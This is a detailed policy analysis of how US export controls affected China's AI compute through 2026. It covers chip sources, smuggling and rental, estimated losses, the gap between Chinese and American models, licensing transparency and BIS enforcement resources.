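By the end of 2025 Chinese developers had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e). Without the controls they might have had between 3.4 million and 5 million. The loss was probably growing in 2026, when Chinese companies wanted far more chips than they could get. It is less apparent in the performance of their models, which by one measure came within a few per cent of the best American ones that autumn. Nearly all the figures below are estimates, and the statements that DeepSeek trained on smuggled chips are allegations by officials and news organisations.

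### Where China's computing power came from

ChinaTalk counted four sources of compute, up to the end of 2025:

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
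| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for lawful imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Nearly half of the lawfully imported compute came from about 1.5 million H20s. Chinese buyers paid almost $18 billion for them before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about $12,000 per chip but $80,000 per H100e, while Megaspeed agreed to pay about $31,000 per chip for H100 servers. The H20 was a very expensive way to buy compute for training, though it was much better value for running finished models.

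Huawei's 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 stronger 910Cs made up more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute. The compute estimate uses the chips' rated speeds, which ChinaTalk doubts they always reach. The number of chips may also be too high. Epoch AI cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs in 2024, which would leave more than a million Huawei chips for 2025. The market research firm IDC counted only about 812,000 shipped that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Using IDC's number would lower the total by roughly 130,000 H100e.

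The rental estimate is the weakest. ChinaTalk simulated it from known and suspected foreign clusters, with an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e, a range so wide that the true figure is close to unknown. Distance is not a serious obstacle to using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use such distant chips this way.

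With lawful imports and Chinese-made chips alone, China would have had about 1.4 million H100e. Smuggling and renting together doubled that.

### Compared with American holdings

The world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of that computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips, rented chips, and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. Chinese companies had access to about 14% by ChinaTalk's broader count.

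Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share was equivalent to about 14 million Nvidia H100 chips. Google alone had the equivalent of around 5 million, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China, mostly in chips of its own design.

Owners rent out much of this compute, some of it to Chinese customers, so a comparison of developers is more useful. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e, with Anthropic probably above 1 million. China's 2.8 million had to serve every developer in the country and cloud customers, and also run video recommendations and state surveillance. In the second of ChinaTalk's two estimates, Nick Corvino calculated that all Chinese training would need a dedicated pool of only about 128,000 H100e.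 Corvino assumed these chips would run at 80% of capacity for four months a year, so a developer that trains continuously would need fewer.

### What Chinese companies might have bought

A low case and a high case give a rough range for how much computing power Chinese developers had lost to the controls by the end of 2025. The low case assumes that Chinese companies spend the same amount of money but can buy H100s at the price Megaspeed agreed to pay. The $18 billion they spent on 1.5 million H20s would then buy about 588,000 H100s instead. Buyers of smuggled chips would also get more for their money, because they would no longer pay a resale markup. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, and the low case uses 1.5, with everything else unchanged.

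| Source | Actual H100e | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports other than H20s | 239,000 | 239,000 |
| Chips bought with the H20 money | 224,000 | 588,000 |
| Chips bought with the smuggling money | 452,000 | 678,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 1.03 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 3.4 million |

On these assumptions, Chinese companies lost about 600,000 H100e to the controls, or 17% of the computing power they would otherwise have had. The true loss was probably larger, because companies tend to spend more when their money buys more, and some would have chosen Nvidia over Huawei. But some H20 buyers only wanted to run models and wouldn't have swapped their H20s for fewer H100s.

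The high case assumes that Chinese companies would have had a quarter of the world's compute, or 5 million H100e, about as much as Google. The quarter is a judgement. China supplied 13% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025, when Nvidia could sell only weakened chips there, so about twice that share seems possible if Nvidia could have sold its full range. In this case, Chinese companies lost 2.2 million H100e, or 43% of the compute they would have had.

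The extra chips in the high case would have cost roughly $40 billion to $67 billion at the prices in Megaspeed's orders. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could more than double their combined capital spending to about $104 billion in 2026, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). That implies they spent less than $52 billion in 2025. Buying the extra chips would therefore have taken about another year of their entire capital spending, or large state subsidies.

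Smuggling chips and renting foreign servers replaced about 70% of the computing power that Chinese developers would otherwise have lost to the controls in the low case, and about 40% in the high case. Both figures are somewhat too high, because Chinese companies would have rented some foreign servers even without the controls.

The controls explain only part of the American lead. The five American companies had about 11 million H100e more than all of China, and the controls directly account for 0.6 million to 2.2 million of that gap. The effect could be up to twice as large if, without the controls, every additional chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for an American company. Most of the rest is probably because American companies spent far more.

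The loss appears to be faster in 2026. China Money Network reports a projected domestic supply of 3.5 million AI chips for the year, about a million of them made overseas, against demand of more than 5 million. That projection looks optimistic. IDC's figures imply that companies shipped about 2 million AI chips in China in the first half of the year, including Nvidia's, so Chinese makers would have to ship at least 2.2 million in the second half to meet the projection.

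The compute lost to a shortage of 1.5 million chips depends on which chips are missing. If they are like the average Chinese-made chip in ChinaTalk's count, which is worth about 0.37 H100e, the shortage is around 550,000 H100e. If buyers would have bought a B300 in place of each one, it is about 3.75 million H100e. Even the lower figure is close to the low-case loss for the whole period up to the end of 2025, which supports McGuire's argument that the damage grows as AI needs more chips.

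Chinese developers were making up for some of the lost computing power by renting chips abroad. China Money Network reports that Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia from Oracle. If they are all B300s, the lease would provide about 250,000 H100 equivalents, more than half of what ChinaTalk estimates was smuggled in total through 2025. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes further deals of this size uncertain.

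### What a smuggled chip is worth

Smuggled chips perform the same as legal ones but cost more. Three brokers in Epoch AI's list of reported cases sold chips for about $48,000 to $52,000 each, roughly 60% more than Megaspeed's price for an H100 in a server.

Smuggled chips also tend to come in small lots. A developer who wanted 2,000 might have to buy from several sellers and could end up with A100s and H100s in servers from three manufacturers. Mixing chips is a serious problem for training because the fast chips in a cluster have to wait for the slow ones at every step. The cluster also needs matching high-speed switches and cables, which have to be found separately. Small lots are less of a problem for running models, since one server with eight chips can often answer users' requests on its own.

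Repairs matter more as a cluster grows. With thousands of chips, failures are routine, and a single one can stop a training run until engineers replace the chip and restart from the last saved copy. An operator without a warranty must keep spares or find an independent repairer. Keeping one spare for every ten B300 servers, at the grey-market price of about $1 million each, raises the cost per working server to about $1.1 million.

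The Next Web reported that Huang based his June 2026 "dead end" claim on these difficulties. Nvidia benefits if buyers believe the claim, because that discourages smuggling and makes the company's past sales look less dangerous.

There is good evidence against the general claim. Reuters reported in July 2025 that around a dozen small companies in China were repairing banned Nvidia chips. One in Shenzhen handled up to 500 chips a month and had a server room for testing them under realistic conditions. A repair business of that size is hard to explain unless many customers were running the chips heavily, though some of the chips may have been A100s that arrived legally before October 2022.

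A later Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures found over $3 billion of computing projects designed around H100s, H200s and H800s. Some customers were already using restricted chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), but at other sites, including one in Gansu province, it was unclear whether the chips had arrived. The $3 billion includes buildings and power systems. Even if all of it were spent on H200 servers at Megaspeed's price, it would buy only about 100,000 chips. The documents do not show how customers obtained the chips, and some of the H800s may have been bought legally in 2023.

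Some smuggled lots were also big enough to train large models. The broker known as William arranged 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance maker, enough to complete DeepSeek's main V3 training run in about seven weeks. Buyers of whole smuggled servers avoid much of the work of assembling loose parts.

Huang may still be right about the largest systems. None of these reports shows tens of thousands of smuggled chips working as one cluster. A liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwells probably depends more on its manufacturer than an eight-chip server does, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well outside engineers can repair Nvidia's hardware. Per H100e, smuggled compute is probably worth a little less than legal compute for running models and considerably less for training frontier models.

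### Shortages at Chinese developers

Developers' statements are better evidence of scarcity than any count of chips, although companies can use a shortage to excuse weak results. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions to its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand had outgrown its computing power. American developers have also had to limit popular services, so the export controls did not necessarily cause this shortage, but Moonshot could not lawfully import Blackwell chips to fix it.

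In November 2025 Tencent told investors that the supply of AI chips would keep its equipment spending that year below what it had planned. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computation to train it.

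Corvino's estimate seems inconsistent with these complaints. He adds up the chips that Chinese developers need for their work, about 558,000 H100e, and assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are in use at any moment, with the rest in transit, being installed, waiting between training runs or in reserve. This gives a total of 2.8 million H100e. But a country so short of chips would surely try to use more of them. If 30% were in use, the total would fall to 1.9 million, and at 10% it would rise to 5.6 million.

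China could have had both idle chips and a shortage of computing power. Many of the idle chips may be weak, or may belong to local governments and companies that don't train large models. Demand was also growing very fast, so a surplus in December 2025 could have become a shortage by July 2026. Corvino calculates that a fivefold rise in AI use during 2026 would require about 11 million H100e at the same rate of utilisation.

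### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's models convinced many people that the controls had failed. The company wrote that it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until October 2023. ChinaTalk adds 50% to the disclosed training time, because Chinese developers have reason to make their methods look efficient and to understate how many chips they have. Even with that addition, a few thousand chips would have been enough to train V3. In 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged owning A100s, which it said it used for early experiments before training its R1 model on H800s.

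US officials and journalists have made more serious claims:

- In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. Nvidia replied that, according to its review, DeepSeek had used H800s that it acquired lawfully.
- In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. Companies had allegedly set up data centres abroad, let suppliers inspect them, then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched, but said it follows up every tip.
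- In February 2026 an unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

DeepSeek did not publicly answer the claims in detail. It is not a defendant in any of the criminal cases described earlier, and the officials did not publish their evidence. Nvidia's reply in June 2025 covered models that DeepSeek had already released, so it could be accurate even if the later allegations are true. Nvidia's dismissal of the claim about dismantled data centres as far-fetched has looked weaker since March 2026, when prosecutors accused the Supermicro defendants of showing inspectors thousands of dummy servers.

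Whether DeepSeek used smuggled chips matters less for V3 and R1, which it could plausibly have trained on lawful H800s, than for its later models. If those models needed Blackwells, DeepSeek's progress after 2025 is evidence that smuggling worked, and a poor guide to how well Chinese developers can do without American chips. China Money Network reports that DeepSeek is now building data centres with large numbers of Huawei chips.

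### The gap between Chinese and American models

Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had ranked first in a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks on its own. By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

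Percentages like these can make the models look closer than they are. When the best models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores are close even if one would do much better on harder work. Test scores also don't measure a company's capacity to serve users, which Moonshot ran short of. Gaps measured in months avoid some of these problems. Mallaby estimated a gap of three to six months. After the November restrictions, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months.

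If the controls took away between a sixth and two-fifths of China's compute, distillation may help explain why the gap stayed small. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which can save much of the expensive work of discovering how to produce good answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the claim. If distillation is important, the gap understates the effect of the controls, because Chinese developers are using the results of American compute.

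Efficiency is another explanation. Bloomberg Intelligence says Chinese developers take a leaner approach that may give up some performance. The shortage of chips probably encouraged this. But when Chinese developers publish their methods, as DeepSeek has often done, American developers can apply them to many more chips. So efficiency can help a Chinese developer catch up without giving it a lasting lead.

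A lack of talent probably isn't holding Chinese developers back, given what they have achieved with fewer chips. A lack of money is harder to rule out. DeepSeek's chief executive said money wasn't the problem, but DeepSeek has a wealthy owner, and a smaller company might be short of both chips and cash. American companies would have outspent Chinese ones even without the controls.

Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed. Test scores alone don't show whether the controls worked, because a small gap could mean that compute matters little, that smuggling and renting supplied enough of it, or that distillation made up the difference. The November 2026 restrictions may help separate these explanations. If Chinese models fall behind over the next year while developers keep their engineers and money, the most likely cause would be reduced access to chips or to American models' answers.

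### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

People who say the controls backfired often cite a fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 55%, but the two numbers come from different sources. Huang gave the first in an interview with Citadel Securities, saying Nvidia "went from 95% market share to zero percent" (SlashGear, *Nvidia's Market Share Plummeted In China*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* treats the 95% as the company's own claim. The 55% comes from an IDC report that Reuters saw, which counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards among about 4 million shipped in China in 2025 (Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, 2026).

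Nvidia's share of China's AI-chip market fell further to 34% in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's reached 28%, according to newer IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

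Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market, which seems incompatible with a 34% share. The likely explanation is that many of the cards were less powerful. Chinese technology companies have been buying Nvidia's workstation cards, such as the RTX Pro 6000D, for simpler jobs. IDC did not say which models it counted or whether they included B200s and B300s.

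The shift from Nvidia to Huawei was larger in computing power than in the number of cards. If Nvidia's 678,000 cards each performed about as well as an H20, they provided around 100,000 H100e. Huawei's 572,000 chips would have provided roughly 320,000 to 440,000 H100e, depending on how many were 910Cs. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as China's main source of new AI compute, measured by rated speed. In 2024, about a million lawful Nvidia GPUs reached China, compared with 200,000 chips from Huawei.

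The controls did not necessarily cause Huawei's growth. Chinese chipmakers were already selling about as much as they could make, so extra customers could not have raised output much in the short run. Extra demand could raise prices and profits, and with them investment in new factories, but those take years to build. Beijing was also pushing companies towards domestic chips, for example by restricting the H20. In November 2026 the news agency AFP reported an expert view that seems about right, which is that tighter curbs limit access to chips in the short term and add to the incentive to make them in China (AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026).

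Chinese chips have also not yet replaced Nvidia's where the loss matters most, in developing the most advanced models. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) found that developers still preferred Nvidia for these models. Many have built their systems around CUDA, Nvidia's software, and switching takes engineers' time. Chinese companies have reportedly pre-ordered more than two million of Nvidia's next workstation cards, the RTX Pro 5500, which suggests that Huawei cannot supply everything they need. If about a million of the 3.5 million "domestic" chips expected in 2026 come from factories overseas, part of China's replacement for American chips still depends on manufacturers that US rules can reach.

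## Whether the controls made China's purchases harder to see

The export controls made it much harder to count the American AI chips in China and to find out who sold them. They had less effect on what outsiders know about where the chips are and how they are used, because little of that was public before 2022 either. Some purchases stayed easy to find. Blacklisted universities, for example, were still publishing theirs in autumn 2026. Officials can count licensed sales more easily, but keep most of the details confidential. Nearly all the evidence below comes from procurement records, company disclosures and press reports, and no court has examined it.

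### Number, owner, location and use

An outside observer might want to know how many advanced American chips China has, who owns them, where they are and what the owners use them for. The answers depend on how the owners got the chips:

| | Before October 2022 | Licensed sales | Smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Rough totals from Nvidia's revenue | BIS knows what it approved; the public sees revenue later | Estimates only |
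| Owner | State buyers, from procurement records; few others | Named in the licence application, usually confidential | State buyers, from procurement records; few others |
| Location | Seldom public | Stated to BIS, hard to check | Seldom public |
| Use | What buyers chose to publish | Stated to BIS, hard to check | What buyers chose to publish |

Until August 2022 Nvidia needed no licence to sell an A100 to most Chinese customers, so BIS received no applications for those sales. The main thing that has become harder since then is counting the chips China buys. ChinaTalk's upper bound for lawful imports through 2025 is 1.4 times its lower bound, but its upper bound for smuggled chips is about seven times the lower. In Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, the upper bound is more than five times the lower.

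Export controls can both reduce the number of chips China gets and make those chips harder to track. If the controls replaced 100,000 lawful sales with 40,000 smuggled chips, China would have fewer chips, and outsiders would know less about the ones it had. These are separate effects, and proving that one occurred does not show how large the other is.

The controls also made people look harder for China's chip purchases. When anyone in China could buy an A100, reporters had little reason to search Chinese tenders for one. Much of what the public now knows about Chinese buyers comes from people checking whether the ban worked, so comparing what was known before and after the ban probably understates how much the controls hid.

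### Hidden sellers and hidden owners

A purchase can be public even when the original seller is unknown. Sharetronic, a Shenzhen AI company, disclosed invoices from May and June 2025 for 276 Supermicro servers with H100 or H200 chips and 32 Dell servers, worth about $92 million, according to Particle.news' *Shenzhen AI Firm Discloses $92 Million in Servers With Banned Nvidia Chips*. At eight chips per server, that is nearly 2,500 chips. The invoices don't identify the original seller. Supermicro and Dell say they have no record of selling to Sharetronic, which says it bought through legal channels.

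In other cases it is unclear who owns the buyer, as with Megaspeed after its sale to a little-known Singaporean. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two more Nvidia customers, both in California, with Chinese owners. Their purchases may be lawful under the loophole for sales inside the United States, but a sale that benefits a Chinese company can then look domestic in Nvidia's books.

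In September 2026 Asia Times covered an investigation into how the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker had freely exported Nvidia's most advanced chips through a loophole in the Entity List. The description fits Aivres, the Inspur affiliate that equipped Megaspeed. The same month, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) put the value of restricted chips reaching Chinese buyers in the billions of dollars. That scale is plausible because the large Aivres orders in Megaspeed's records alone total about $2.4 billion. But an estimate like Ferreira's may include chips that never entered China.

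Billing in third countries also makes it harder to tell where chips go. Most of the data-centre chips that Nvidia invoices in Singapore are for American customers, but a smuggler's order is easier to miss among so many lawful ones.

### What stayed in public view

Dealers in China made little effort to hide. In July 2025 the Financial Times found restricted chips advertised on the social media apps Douyin and Xiaohongshu, with photographs of boxes bearing server makers' logos. One distributor told the newspaper that the trade was "like a seafood market" (*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*). Such advertisements show outsiders which models are for sale and at what price, but not how many are sold or who buys them.

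Procurement records identify some of the buyers. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 public documents for an August 2024 New York Times article and identified 12 state-affiliated bodies that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the controls began. Some were on the Entity List, and others were large state universities or laboratories. The newspaper traced chips to research on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters, according to The Decoder. C4ADS also found from trade records that a Vietnamese company appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted chips, and that it sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing.

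The Chinese military was almost as open. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government records for WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. The military published the notices through its own official channels, and many named Nvidia products. Tom's Hardware reported that one cybersecurity unit wanted servers with A100s to run a password-cracking tool. The records covered six years, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), so they start before the controls. Reporters could also use them to check Jensen Huang's assurance that China's military doesn't rely on Nvidia's chips.

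This openness makes sense because the buyers were not breaking Chinese law. A university in Xi'an must publish its tenders under Chinese procurement rules, and US export law gives it no reason to stop unless it fears losing its supplier.

However, procurement records are nearly useless for counting chips. C4ADS found 56 chips in about six months of records. At Epoch AI's median estimate, more than 2,000 times as many would have entered China in that time. Private companies such as DeepSeek don't publish tenders, and public databases cover only a fraction of state purchases.

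A tender also shows only what a buyer wanted. McFaul and Bresnick call the military's documents a "wish list" in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists a request from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The university had not yet awarded the contract.

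### Whether the records disappeared

Later searches kept finding purchases by Chinese institutions, which suggests that publicity about the 2024 study did not frighten them into silence. WireScreen found that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and other Nvidia chips between November 2025 and May 2026. A CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted chips. Two of them, both known for military ties, had done so within the previous few months.

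The most recent purchase is also one of the best documented. According to *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, Reuters, 2026), Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has deep ties to the military and is on the US blacklist, bought two H200s in October 2026. It paid 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000, according to *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). That is around $61,000 per chip, twice what Megaspeed agreed to pay for H200s in servers. So outsiders can still get a rough idea from the records of how scarce the chips are.

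But the records have become harder to interpret. C4ADS found restricted chips in large orders that covered many products and suppliers. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled these orders. A company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor supplied four A100s for a state telecoms institute. Official data sometimes conceal the buyer's name, which The Wire China says generally means the buyer is a sensitive state body. Costello mapped 374 companies involved in the military's purchases and found that its buyers increasingly used intermediaries, shell companies and firms that rent out computing power.

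Costello also found that procurement records often disguised American chips inside "domestic" Chinese servers. Beijing wants state bodies to buy Chinese hardware, so a buyer may be hiding the Nvidia chip from Chinese officials as much as from American ones. US controls may therefore not be the main reason for the disguise.

These studies cannot show whether the share of purchases on public record has fallen, because they searched different databases for different chips over different periods. Repeating the 2024 search on each later year's documents would answer the question much better, but it would miss buyers who stopped publishing them and bought through a private company instead.

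### How much a licence reveals

Even a licensed buyer can be hard to trace, although the licence application names the buyer and BIS reviews it. In November 2026, New York Times reporters looked for two Chinese companies that the Commerce Department had approved to handle H200s. In *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish version of their report, Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) describe the registered address of one of them, New Matrix, as a bare grey shell with wires hanging in place of lights, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. New Matrix, which had permission to build H200s into AI computers, was 17 months old and wasn't listed in the building's directory.

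The second company is 至索 (Zhisuo), according to SETN's *美准中企經手輝達晶片 紐時揭兩公司辦公室空蕩、背景關係可疑*, a Taiwanese summary of the investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that receptionists at the two buildings did not know the companies. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese corporate records linked New Matrix's owners to Wise Road Capital. The Commerce Department had blacklisted that private equity fund in 2024 for allegedly helping Beijing acquire sensitive chip companies.

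An empty office doesn't prove that a company is a front, since a young firm may register one address and work at another. New Matrix also may not have received any chips, and AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) notes that the reporting gave no quantity. But the case does show that BIS can approve a named buyer without establishing who is behind it, or at least without that being obvious to a visitor. Haste may have contributed. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

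The reporters could still check New Matrix's name and address, because licensing had put them on file in Washington. A buyer on the grey market doesn't have to provide either.

The public rarely sees such files, and even Congress has struggled to get them. In November 2020 the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked BIS for licensing data on every Chinese company on the Entity List. Six months later it received data on two, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. It had received nothing more when McCaul (2023) wrote *BIS Oversight Request Renewal*.

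The committee's current chairman, Brian Mast, used his powers under the 2018 export control law to publish licence data on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on what the committee alleges are "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales.

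The U.S. records are more detailed than any smuggling study could have been, especially on how many chips Chinese companies wanted, though buyers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need. But the records don't show how many chips arrived. The entries cover December 2025 to May 2026 and are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

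Officials have been vague about deliveries since then. In February 2026 an official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). By July Kessler was calling the number very small and "trivial", without giving a figure (ChinaTechNews' *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026)).

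In November, Mills, citing the Times, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. At Megaspeed's price, those chips would be worth nearly $19 billion. Yet H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to AiSeek. Either the chips arrived very quickly after that, or the 600,000 figure refers to something else, perhaps approved orders. BIS had approved the sale of almost 580,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), which is close enough to suggest the second explanation. If outsiders can't tell whether 600,000 lawful chips are in Hong Kong, licensed sales are much less transparent than people tend to assume.

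Licensing also reveals less after the chips are delivered. The conditions on H200 sales are difficult to audit and enforce once they are in China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). BIS can require Tencent to screen its customers, but it can't easily find out whether one of them is working for the army.

### What the lost information costs

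The most practical harm is misjudging what China can do. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers had between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100e of compute available at the end of 2025, or between about a third and nearly all of what Google owned. If the 580,000 Nvidia chips were all H200s, allowing them would add about a third to China's compute at the bottom of that range and an eighth at the top. Officials who underestimate the total could think a large sale is more dangerous than it is, or could decide the controls are pointless if they overestimate it.

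Smuggling accounts for only part of this uncertainty. ChinaTalk's range for rented chips is about as wide as its range for smuggled ones, and its range for Chinese-made chips is roughly half as wide. The controls pushed developers towards all three sources, though Beijing also pushed them towards Chinese chips.

It is harder to measure how much the controls hid military use. A tender that names an A100 and its purpose can lead investigators to a weapons laboratory. If the same laboratory rents computing power from a Chinese firm, it doesn't need to publish which chips it uses, and the firm's supplier may be a shell company. But military units could rent computing power or buy through resellers even before 2022, and a lawfully sold H200 in a Chinese cloud would be as hard to trace as a smuggled one. The controls probably made tracing somewhat harder, but there is little evidence of a large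 change.

### A small hidden stock or a large visible one

Supporters of the controls can accept all of this and still think it is more important to restrict China's access to the chips than to know exactly how many it buys. Mast argued in January 2026 that if Nvidia could sell its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)).

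The rough figures support this reply. By the end of 2025 the controls had deprived Chinese developers of perhaps 0.6 million to 2.2 million H100e. The uncertainty about how much they still had spans a wider range, 3 million H100e, but the two numbers measure different harms. A chip that never reached China can't train a model there, while uncertainty does harm only when it leads someone to a worse decision. Officials can allow for that uncertainty by planning for the high end of the range.

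The case for open sales also looks weaker when the different kinds of visibility are considered separately. Selling more chips lawfully would give the United States a much better count of China's purchases and the names of the first buyers, but it would reveal little about where the chips went next or how they were used. The United States would be accepting many more chips in China in return for about half of the information it wants.

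Visibility matters more to people who, like Mallaby, want Washington and Beijing to cooperate on AI. Any agreement to limit computing power would require both sides to know roughly how much the other had. A hidden stock of several hundred thousand chips would be a serious obstacle to such an agreement, even if China would have owned more chips without the controls. Lawful sales also give the seller some continuing influence, since a buyer who wants repairs and next year's chips has a reason to answer questions. Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200 weakens that argument for now, because customers who can't import the chips have nothing to lose by refusing to answer.

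Software that reports a chip's location could in principle allow export controls to keep China's stock of chips small without making it harder to see, if the software worked on chips whose owners wanted to hide them.

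## Whether enforcement can shrink the flow

Better enforcement could probably reduce smuggling, but nobody has yet shown that it has. BIS has little money compared with the trade it polices, and most of its checks test what a buyer declares, which a careful smuggler can fake. Using the chip itself to confirm its location would be cheap and harder to fool, though it wouldn't find a chip whose owner keeps it offline. By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some kind of check. The costs and ratings below are researchers' estimates, and most of the smuggling schemes that illustrate the weaknesses are still allegations.

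### What BIS has to spend

The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write that even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap, and they also blame outdated technology for its difficulties. The request covers the whole agency. In 2025, CNAS put BIS's spending on enforcing all its export controls at about $55 million a year.

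Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 was 280,000 smuggled chips, which would be worth roughly $9 billion to $12 billion. The enforcement budget was about 0.5% of that value. The servers that prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants sent to China in three weeks were worth more than the entire 2027 budget request. The lawful trade is much larger still. Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 was $216 billion, about 480 times the request.

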